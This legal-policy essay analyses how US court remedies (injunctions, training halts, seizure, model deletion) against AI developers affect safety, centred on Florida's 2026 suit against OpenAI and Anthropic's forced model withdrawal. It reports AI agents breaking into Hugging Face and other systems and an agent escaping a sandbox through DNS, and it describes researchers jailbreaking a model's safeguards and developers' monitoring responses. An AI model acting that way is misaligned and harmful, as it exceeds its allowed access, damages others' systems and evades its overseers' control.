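# Court Remedies Against AI Developers and Their Effects on Safety

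## What courts can order, and what makes a powerful model unusual property

A remedy is what a court orders after finding, or provisionally finding before trial, that a defendant broke the law. In US civil cases the usual remedy is money. Judges can also order a company to stop doing something, change how it works or give up its profits, and in rare cases they put an outsider in charge of it. Companies that build AI models now face enough lawsuits for these remedies to matter to them. Their most valuable possession is a trained model, a large file of numbers that anyone with a copy can run. The law of remedies developed around land, goods and money, and a judge who applies it to such a file can make the public safer or less safe, depending on details that no one in court may think to raise.

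### Who sues, and what they ask for

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive and unfair business practices, usually investigates before it accuses anyone. In October 2026, after safety incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, it sent both companies subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and covered marketing materials and internal documents, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

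Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, and attorneys general from eight more states sued the company on October 14. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the eight states coordinated and share the same lawyers but filed separately. Courts in nine states may therefore consider many of the same claims in parallel, and they could issue conflicting orders about the same product.

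Private plaintiffs sue too. In the same week, four people who say ChatGPT harmed them, or their representatives, filed suits in San Francisco, and a mother and her two children brought a proposed class action over the collection of children's data. Competitors are the last group, and they stand to gain if a court stops a rival. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to take the secrets, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026).

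These plaintiffs seek two kinds of remedies, damages and equitable relief. Damages are money that compensates for harm, and government plaintiffs can often also collect civil penalties. Equitable relief covers orders other than damages, mainly injunctions (orders to do or stop doing something) and disgorgement (an order to give up the profits of wrongdoing). A judge weighs fairness and hardship before granting equitable relief, and may refuse it even to a plaintiff who has won.

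Most of the government suits ask for both money and court orders. Florida wants civil penalties and an order barring OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The eight states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT. They also want to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The court orders probably matter more for safety, because a developer that only pays damages can keep running the same model.

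### When a judge will grant an injunction

The standard test for a permanent injunction, the kind that follows a trial, comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange, L.L.C.* (2006). MercExchange held a patent on a type of online marketplace, and a jury found that eBay had infringed it. The trial judge refused an injunction anyway. The appeals court reversed, on the theory that a patent owner who wins should get one in all but exceptional cases. The Supreme Court rejected both courts' reasoning because each had leaned on a blanket rule. A plaintiff must instead show four things:

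1. It has suffered an irreparable injury.
2. Legal remedies such as damages cannot adequately compensate for that injury.
3. The balance of hardships between plaintiff and defendant justifies an equitable remedy.
4. A permanent injunction would not disserve the public interest.

The Court said that this matched its treatment of copyright, and many suits against AI developers concern copyrighted training data. An author who wins such a suit is therefore not automatically entitled to have the model switched off.

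Justice Kennedy, writing separately for four justices, warned that when a patented invention is a small component of a product, the patent owner can use the threat of an injunction to extract far more than the invention is worth. In such cases, damages may be enough. A model trained on millions of documents, a few of them unlawfully obtained, closely resembles such a product. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, argues in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) that orders to destroy models pose the same danger, because they could turn small, easily settled claims into lawsuits that threaten a company's survival.

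A court can issue a preliminary injunction before anyone has proved anything at trial. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), a plaintiff must establish that it is likely to succeed on the merits, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of equities tips in its favor, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Environmental groups had sued to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training off California because the sound can injure whales and dolphins. Lower courts had ordered the Navy to shut the sonar down whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and to reduce its power in certain sea conditions. The Supreme Court struck down both restrictions.

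The Supreme Court held in that ruling that irreparable harm must be likely. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of harm, which the Court called too lenient. This is a problem for anyone who wants a court to prevent an AI catastrophe, since the usual argument for caution is that a disaster would be terrible even if it is improbable. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, preferred a sliding scale on which a very strong legal case could make up for a lower likelihood of harm.

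Another passage in *Winter* helps plaintiffs. The Court found it relevant that the Navy had trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years, and that the training was not a new activity with completely unknown effects. No developer of a frontier model could point to a similar record.

The remedy also has to fit the wrong. The environmental groups' underlying claim was that the Navy owed the public an environmental impact statement, and the Court saw no basis for stopping the Navy's training exercises while it wrote one. By the same logic, a state that proves OpenAI advertised ChatGPT deceptively could more easily justify an order about advertising than a halt to model training. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 motion in which Florida sought roughly such a halt, aimed at new models built without independent guardrails.

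Finally, the justices deferred heavily to senior officers on what the Navy needed, though they said that military interests do not always win. A developer that raises national security on its own behalf has a weaker claim to deference. Its claim might be stronger if the government supports it with sworn statements.

Both tests are federal, but the nine state cases are in state courts, which apply their own versions. These are usually similar, though statutes sometimes relax them for government plaintiffs. Under either federal test, a judge can consider how an order would affect people who are not parties to the case when weighing the public interest. In *Winter*, the trial judge addressed the public interest and the balance of hardships in a single long sentence, which the Supreme Court treated as a serious failing.

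### Whom an order binds, and what happens if a company disobeys

*Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026) reprints Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs the form of an injunction. Rule 65(d) requires the order to state its terms specifically and describe in reasonable detail the acts it restrains or requires, without referring to another document. An order to "make the model safe" would almost certainly fail this requirement. An order not to offer the model to users under 18 might meet it, as might an order to run a named test before each release, provided the test has already been written down.

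The same rule limits who must obey. An injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and attorneys, and others "in active concert or participation" with them, provided that they have actual notice of it. A rival laboratory with no connection to the defendant can still build what the court has forbidden, and an engineer who resigns and joins that rival usually can too. Plaintiffs try to name many defendants at the start. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), for example, names five OpenAI entities as well as Altman, presumably so that no part of the corporate group can claim the order doesn't apply to it.

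A plaintiff who wants an injunction before trial must also post security under Rule 65(c), in an amount the judge considers proper, to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrongful. Federal agencies are exempt. A private person trying to stop a large developer from releasing a product might not be able to afford even a modest fraction of the possible losses, although judges have wide discretion in setting the amount.

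Disobeying a court order is contempt. Judges commonly respond with fines that grow until the company complies, and they can jail individuals who refuse. Under Rule 70, if a judgment requires a specific act and the defendant fails to perform it in time, the court may appoint someone else to do it at the defendant's expense. A genuine inability to comply is generally a defense to contempt.

Many cases end without a ruling. In a consent order, the defendant agrees to terms that bind it like any other order, but no court decides the disputed law. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized such orders with Cox Media Group and two other firms, which must pay $930,000 in total to settle charges that they deceived customers about an "AI-powered" marketing service. A litigated judgment takes longer and can be appealed, but it clarifies the law for other companies, while a consent order mostly shows what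 one defendant was willing to accept. The parties can also agree to terms that a judge might never have imposed after a trial. Precedents in this field therefore need careful reading, since no court had yet ruled on whether the law supports the FTC's model deletion orders when Wilf-Townsend surveyed them in 2025.

### The model as property

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and together they determine the model's output for any input. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Wilf-Townsend describes the weights as the main asset a developer gets for its spending on data, computing power and electricity, and cites estimates that training cost about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models date from 2023, and later models have not always cost more. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, reportedly cost a few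 tens of millions of dollars to train.

A trained model is easy to copy. Five hundred billion weights stored at two bytes each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has that drive can largely reproduce the model's abilities without any training. They would still need specialized chips to run it, but a small group with bad intentions would need far fewer than a company serving the public.

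A copy of a model's weights includes only some of its safeguards, meaning the training, filters, monitoring and security that limit misuse, theft and unwanted behavior. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights, so the copy keeps that protection, although a person who controls the copy can often remove it with further training. The filters that screen requests, the systems that flag suspicious accounts and the people who respond to alarms stay with the developer.

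Powerful models also need constant attention. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had misbehaved, for instance by getting around guardrails or escaping closed test environments. Most of the incidents examined by then were not known to have caused real-world harm. People still have to read the reports and fix the problems, so a court order that leaves the model running while those people lose their jobs removes a safeguard, even if the order's text does not mention it.

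How much a court can do depends heavily on where the copies of a model are. Users reach a hosted model over the internet, but it runs on servers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can change it overnight or turn it off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A judge can order its developer to take down the download page, but copies already on other people's machines keep working. Those people have no connection to the lawsuit, so Rule 65(d) normally keeps an injunction from binding them, and the developer cannot be held in contempt for failing to retrieve files it cannot reach.

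### Six questions to ask of any remedy

Two remedies that look equally severe on paper can have opposite effects on safety. These questions help to tell them apart:

1. Who can reach the model afterwards?
2. Are safeguards and security maintained?
3. Where does development move?
4. Who loses a service they rely on?
5. What evidence survives?
6. How will developers behave in anticipation?

A court might allow the seizure of a chemical factory to make sure its owner can pay a judgment. Rule 64 lets federal courts use whatever seizure procedures state law provides. An officer padlocks the gate, and nobody gets in without permission. The plant is dangerous if neglected, but any competent chemical engineer can be hired to watch the tanks. Customers turn to other suppliers, who need months or years to add capacity. The paperwork is in the office, and an expert can inspect the equipment.

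A hosted model is harder to seize and manage than a factory. An officer can take the servers without knowing whether another copy exists. Whoever stores the seized weights becomes a target for thieves and foreign intelligence services, and court evidence rooms were not built to keep them out. If the service keeps running under new management, it needs staff who know the model's weaknesses, and they may already have offers from competitors. If the service stops, users can move to another chatbot the same day, perhaps one with weaker safeguards, but businesses that built their software around the model will find it harder to switch.

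Evidence is also easier to lose. Routine deletion may erase records of the model's responses to users unless someone orders them kept. The weights themselves can be evidence, because models sometimes store near-complete copies of parts of their training data, as Wilf-Townsend explains. An order to destroy the model too early could therefore destroy proof of what it was trained on.

The sharpest difference is that a developer can copy a model before officers seize it, while a factory owner cannot duplicate a plant overnight. A developer that hears a seizure is likely can copy the weights to a server abroad within hours, or publish them for anyone to download. After that, no court order would get every copy back.

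## Orders to stop training or releasing new models

If a court order stops a developer before it trains a model, there are no weights for anyone to steal, leak or publish. An order that only stops the release leaves the finished weights on the developer's servers, where staff and possibly intruders can reach them.

On September 28, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a motion asking the circuit court in Highlands County to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails.

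### Florida's case against OpenAI

The motion is part of the lawsuit Florida filed on June 1. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the complaint has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and violations of the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Florida wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, along with damages, disgorgement and an injunction.

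Much of the complaint concerns advertising. The Florida Attorney General describes campaigns that showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, with no warning that it makes mistakes. He contrasts these campaigns with an international study in which about 45% of chatbot answers about world events contained errors.

Another count is for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the use of a road or a river. Florida alleges that OpenAI created a nuisance by releasing ChatGPT in the state without proper safeguards. The traditional remedy is abatement, an order to remove the source of the harm, which could restrict OpenAI much more than an order to stop misleading people about ChatGPT.

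Florida wrote the complaint to keep the case in state court. The state disclaimed all federal claims and said it cited federal statutes only to show public policy. The defendants moved the case to federal court anyway, and a judge in Fort Pierce sent it back in September, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026).

Two weeks later came the motion. As Stan reports its terms, Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from:

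- developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails
- letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT
- collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
- misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy
- giving ChatGPT a human-like manner, including first-person language
- having ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged

Only the restriction on developing models would slow the arrival of more capable systems. To justify it, Florida cites a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and attacked the coding service RubyGems. They also tried to hack US government websites and gained access to a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*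 (Sutton, 2026) reports that some of this happened without OpenAI's knowledge.

Florida's lawyers also use OpenAI's public support for a slowdown against the company, writing, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Walker and Lotz that safe development starts with what companies do themselves, and that OpenAI wants state policies covering the whole industry, "not just one company."

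The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion, which was still pending on November 12, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

### How the motion fares under the usual test

Florida judges ask roughly the same questions as federal judges under *Winter*, but they require less of the state. In *Ware v. Polk County* (2005), a Florida appeals court explained that when a government seeks an injunction to enforce its police power, judges presume irreparable harm and ignore the availability of other legal remedies. Florida's deceptive practices act lets the attorney general seek an injunction against anyone likely to violate it, and lets courts put reasonable restrictions on a defendant's future activities. A judge can also excuse the state from posting security.

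That leaves likelihood of success as the main hurdle. Florida has a decent argument that OpenAI's advertising misled people, but under the reasoning in *Winter*, that argument would support an order about advertising, not a halt to training. The act also excludes claims for personal injury or death, so OpenAI can argue that Florida cannot use it to address the shootings and suicides in the complaint.

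A halt fits the nuisance count better, though Florida precedent is discouraging. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), Miami-Dade County sued gun makers for public nuisance and asked the court to order them to redesign their products. The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because the makers did not control what criminals did with the guns. The appeals court agreed and added that judges cannot use injunctions to enact regulations.

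Florida can answer the point about control, because OpenAI can change ChatGPT at any time and the harm in the agent incidents did not come through a criminal customer. The point about regulation is harder to answer, because a judge who decides what guardrails a frontier model needs is doing something very close to a regulator's job.

If a judge did ask for proof of irreparable harm, the incidents would help, although none of the reported targets appears to be in Florida and most of the incidents examined had done no known harm. The incidents also show that harm can begin before release, which is probably the best argument for restricting development and not just products. The Hugging Face break-in grew out of an internal safety test, so an order against releasing unsafe models would not have prevented it.

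OpenAI could argue that an order to stop training would cause it serious hardship. It took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of $12.3 billion, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. ChatGPT would keep earning money during a training halt, but investors cover losses on that scale because they expect better models. Florida's reply is that OpenAI had already chosen to pause training twice. OpenAI could respond that it needs no order to do what it is already doing. Courts tend to distrust that argument because a company that stops voluntarily can start again once the case ends.

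### What counts as an independent guardrail

Florida's rules on the wording of injunctions are much like Rule 65(d), and the reported terms do not meet them. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* refers to "third-party guardrails," which at least suggests that OpenAI could not approve its own. The terms leave unclear whether further training of an existing model produces a new one, whether the guardrails must prevent hacking or only harmful conversations with children, and whether an auditor paid by OpenAI counts as a third party. An engineer could not tell from this wording whether starting a training run would be contempt.

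A judge could make the term workable by narrowing it. For example, an order could forbid OpenAI to use more than a stated amount of computing power to train a model with access to software tools until a named outside laboratory had confirmed that the training environment could not reach the internet. OpenAI would know what to do, and the order would address a failure that has already happened. But drafting it would take technical knowledge that few courts have, and both sides would need to trust the laboratory.

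Defining "development" too broadly could also block safety work, because developers make models safer largely by training them further. If the order covered every kind of training, it could stop OpenAI from teaching an existing model to resist a newly discovered form of attack. A sensible order would exempt work that only reduces risk, but the parties would then argue about what qualifies.

### One state's power over training done elsewhere

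Florida says its courts have jurisdiction because ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. That is probably enough to bring OpenAI before a Florida judge, but it does not settle how far the judge's order can go. Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI's unlawful practices "in the State of Florida," but OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco and cannot stop training a model for one state only.

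U.S. Supreme Court precedent offers support to both sides. *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996) held that a state may not punish a company in order to change its lawful conduct in other states. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms were elsewhere, and rejected a near-automatic rule against state laws with effects beyond the state's borders. But the California law applied only to pork sold in California. The closest AI equivalent would be an order barring OpenAI from offering Floridians a model without certain safeguards, and OpenAI could then either add the safeguards or leave the state.

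A recent case in Minnesota supports the same conclusion. The state banned AI products that generate fake nude images of people, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law. On September 4, 2026, federal judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it while the constitutional challenge continues. Grok had already changed in Minnesota by then, according to *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). Developers can switch off a feature for the residents of one state, so the ruling gives Florida some support for its terms on minors but very little for a national training halt.

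A training halt would also make conflicting state orders more likely. If a court in another state ordered a change to ChatGPT that required a new model, OpenAI might have to disobey the Florida judge to comply.

### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is an order that forbids speech before it takes place. US courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had failed to overcome this presumption.

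Whether the rule helps OpenAI depends first on whether a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment. In 2025 a federal court in Florida declined to hold that it is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against the maker of Character.AI. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free speech organization FIRE, calls for immediate review of that ruling, arguing that assembling words into intelligible messages is the essence of speech, whatever technology does it. OpenAI has since raised a First Amendment defense against a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*), and it would almost certainly raise one here.

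Two Supreme Court cases on nuisance law are relevant to the dispute. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York close an adult bookstore over prostitution on the premises, because the closure targeted conduct that had nothing to do with books. In *Vance v. Universal Amusement* (1980), it rejected a Texas nuisance law that let judges ban a cinema's future films because earlier ones had been obscene. Florida needs its case to resemble the bookstore case, and the agent incidents help, because an agent that breaks into a server is not expressing an opinion. OpenAI would compare its situation to the cinema's, arguing that a court would be forbidding future models because of what past ones did.

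On this reasoning, the restriction on training may be easier to defend than the one on first-person language, which would directly control ChatGPT's words. The advertising term is easier to defend than either, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims.

Florida could also cite a 1979 case in which a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The judge thought the possible harm was grave enough to justify a prior restraint. But the restraint didn't keep the information secret, and the government dropped the case within months, after other publications had printed similar information.

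Users may have speech rights of their own. In April 2026, a court ordered OpenAI to cut off one allegedly dangerous user's access to ChatGPT for three weeks. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) asks whether it matters that the user was not a party to the case and so could not defend their own speech rights. Banning minors from ChatGPT would raise the same question for every teenager in Florida who uses it.

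### How much time a halt would buy

The strongest public interest argument for a halt is that it gives safety research time to catch up. How much time depends on the competition, as a simple model shows.

Suppose one developer leads and the next is g months behind. A court halts the leader for T months, after which it resumes where it left off. The leader then reaches the next level of capability T months late. The rival, if it continues as before, reaches that level g months after the leader's original date. The frontier advances when either developer gets there, so the order delays it by T or g months, whichever is smaller.

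| Length of halt (T) | Rival's lag (g) | Delay to the frontier | Who arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 1 month | Halted developer |
| 6 months | 9 months | 6 months | Halted developer |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | Rival, by 3 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 3 months | Rival, by 9 months |
| 24 months | 6 months | 6 months | Rival, by 18 months |

If a rival is three months behind, doubling the halt from 6 months to 12 doesn't lengthen the delay and only gives the rival a longer lead. As long as the rival keeps its pace, the delay is at most min(T, g), the shorter of the halt and the rival's lag. It may be less, because a halted developer can still improve its algorithms and install new chips, which lets it make up some of the lost time afterwards.

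The rival probably won't keep the same pace, though. Suppose the order arrives when the leader has m months of work left, and the rival then works at s times its old speed. The delay becomes min(T, (m + g)/s − m). If a 12-month halt begins when the leader is 6 months from its goal and the rival is 9 months away, the order delays the frontier by 3 months if the rival keeps its old speed. If the rival works 20% faster, because it has hired the leader's engineers and won its customers, it finishes after 7.5 months and the delay shrinks to 1.5 months. If it works 50% faster, there is no delay, and if it works faster still, the frontier arrives sooner than it would have without the order.

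Rivals could also slow down, either because they fear being sued next or because they depend on distillation, which here means training their models on the outputs of the leader's. If the rival in this example worked 20% slower, the delay would grow to a little over 5 months. A 50% speedup seems like a lot to expect just because one competitor was halted, so a halt would probably cause some delay, but much less than the length of the order suggests. The delay is also less useful if the developer that takes the lead has weaker safeguards.

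Suing more companies changes g, the relevant gap between developers. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). If they won, g would be the gap between the best of these five and the best developer outside the case, which might well be abroad. That gap is probably wider than the gap between one leading developer and the next, so the same halt would gain more time.

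The nonprofits face many of the same legal problems as Florida. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful" business practices but mostly borrows its definition of unlawful from other laws. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the complaint, they say five practices are unlawful, including building superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. No statute bans either outright, so their case depends heavily on the claim that the practices are a public nuisance. They must also show that they lost money or property themselves, and they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

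Plaintiffs in another suit accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Court orders have an advantage over voluntary restraint because they let companies slow down without making an agreement with competitors that risks antitrust liability.

### What OpenAI's own pauses stopped

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are the closest thing to an experiment with a training halt. On August 18 the company announced that it had slowed development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and to early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

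OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to deploy. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and receives rewards. According to 刘, some of this work had resumed by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI used smaller training runs and evaluations to watch how the models behaved and to test safeguards. It also expanded its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The company estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

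The second pause followed an escape on September 20. An agent working on an information retrieval task in a closed test environment got around the network restrictions through DNS, the internet's address lookup system, and contacted an outside chatbot service. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, describes the response. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it within three more. OpenAI blocked the route in two separate layers of defense. On September 25, it announced that it had paused training, evaluation and tool use for its latest generation of models. ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers kept running.

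OpenAI decided not to restart the training run and planned a new one with more alignment work, meaning training that makes a model less likely to act against its developer's intentions. Under Florida's wording, the new run could count as developing a new model without independent guardrails, which would be forbidden until someone approved the guardrails. The same order might have blocked the small experimental runs that OpenAI used in August to test its safeguards.

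It is unclear how long the second pause lasted. OpenAI gave no end date, saying only that additional safeguards and alignment improvements had to be in place first, and Reuters was still quoting a spokesperson to that effect in mid-November. The spokesperson also said that the pause came after Florida's filing. It did come after the June complaint, but OpenAI announced it three days before the September motion, so the motion can't have caused it.

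A voluntary pause has some clear advantages over a court order. OpenAI acted within days, while Florida's motion was still waiting for a ruling more than six weeks after filing, and engineers who understood the failure chose what to stop. But outsiders have no good way to check what happened. 刘 quotes skeptics who wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a convenient explanation for a training run that went badly. A court could demand sworn reports and punish false ones. OpenAI also chose when to stop and can choose when to resume, under pressure from investors already disappointed with its growth.

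Halting training also takes time to affect the models the public uses. In August, Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases. A judge who wanted to protect users in the next few months would therefore need to restrict releases as well.

### What a legislature could authorize instead

Most of Florida's difficulties come from using consumer protection and nuisance law for a purpose it wasn't designed for. A statute could make unsafe development itself unlawful, and an order to stop would then directly address the violation.

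California nearly restricted the training and release of large AI models in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could fully shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

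The court powers in the bill narrowed as it moved through the legislature. The version introduced in February 2024 let a judge order a model and its weights deleted for a violation. A version from the summer still allowed deletion and full shutdown, but only for a model that had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The final text did not mention deletion and allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief." Its largest fines were up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Courts could impose these fines only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat, but the text did not put that condition on injunctions.

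This last choice was good for safety. A judge could have stopped a developer from training without a safety protocol before anyone was hurt, and would have had to check only whether the protocol existed, not predict a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

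Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would not require outside evaluators to have a license. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

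There is a reasonable case for a high bar, because a government that can stop any model on a vague suspicion could use this power against companies it dislikes. Anthropic had recently faced federal pressure and had to withdraw two of its models in June 2026. But "imminent" is a poor test for training. A half-trained model rarely threatens anyone in the coming days, and by the time a finished one does, the weights exist and someone may have copied them. Even the Hugging Face break-in probably would not have met the standard, since it was serious but not catastrophic.

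The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If the final version barred state consumer protection and nuisance claims about frontier models, Florida could lose the legal basis for its motion, and the federal power replacing it would apply only in an emergency.

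## Orders to withdraw or change a model already in use

A halt to training does not change the version of ChatGPT that people use today. To protect those users, a court would have to order the developer to shut down the deployed model, bar certain users or uses, or change how the model behaves.

### What each order requires

Switching off a hosted model is technically easy. The developer stops its servers from passing requests to the model and tells the cloud companies that resell it to do the same. Anyone with an account can check that the model is off by trying to use it. Checking whether staff still use it internally is harder and requires server logs or sworn statements. The order also has to define the model carefully, because a slightly retrained version with a new name might fall outside the definition. Switching off the model doesn't delete its weights, so the developer can restore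 the service quickly if the court lifts the order, but someone could still steal the weights.

To bar some users, the developer has to know who is using the model. An internet address gives a rough location, though a virtual private network (VPN) can disguise it. Developers can estimate age from behavior or ask for identification. The April 2026 order that cut off one ChatGPT user for three weeks was comparatively simple because it concerned a named person, but even that person could have tried to open a new account. A court could check compliance with test accounts. If an order barred children, for example, the tests should count both the children who get in and the adults who are locked out, because a filter that blocked everyone would do very well on the first count alone.

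A developer can change a model's behavior by rewriting the instructions the model receives before each conversation, by adding classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), or by training the model further. Further training usually takes longer than the other two methods and can change behavior the developer didn't intend to change.

Checking whether a model's behavior has changed as ordered is a statistical problem. If testers run n independent, representative trials and see no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, the model could still fail as often as once in every 1,000 requests, or 1,000 times a day if it receives a million such requests daily. No developer could be sure of obeying an order that forbids every failure. A better order would specify a test, a pass mark and a deadline for fixing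 failures found later.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

The closest test of a sudden shutdown came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. This was an executive action rather than a court remedy, and no judge had found that the company broke any law.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

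On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US government directing it to suspend access to two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone worldwide.

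The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the danger justified the shutdown. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, saw Amazon's findings and concluded that the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). But she appears to be the expert Anthropic had brought in to assess the findings, so her view is not fully independent either. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, the shutdown did very little to reduce attackers'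 ability to hack.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that users who send prompts never receive the model's weights or source code, and that the department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the authority as plausible but the facts as unclear.

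Under Rule 65, a federal judge could have issued an emergency order without notice to the defendant only if sworn facts showed that immediate, irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. The order would have expired after at most 14 days unless the judge extended it for good cause or the defendant consented to an extension. Anthropic's models were unavailable to the public for 18 days, and the letter that led to their removal did not describe the security concern in any detail.

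### What happened to customers, defenders and rivals

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses that had built the models into their work stopped mid-task, usually without any contractual remedy. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on June 23, alleging that losing access was eroding its viability as a business. But Anthropic's older models still worked, so other customers could fall back on them, and Fable had been public for only three days. Switching off a model that companies had relied on for a year would probably do much more damage.

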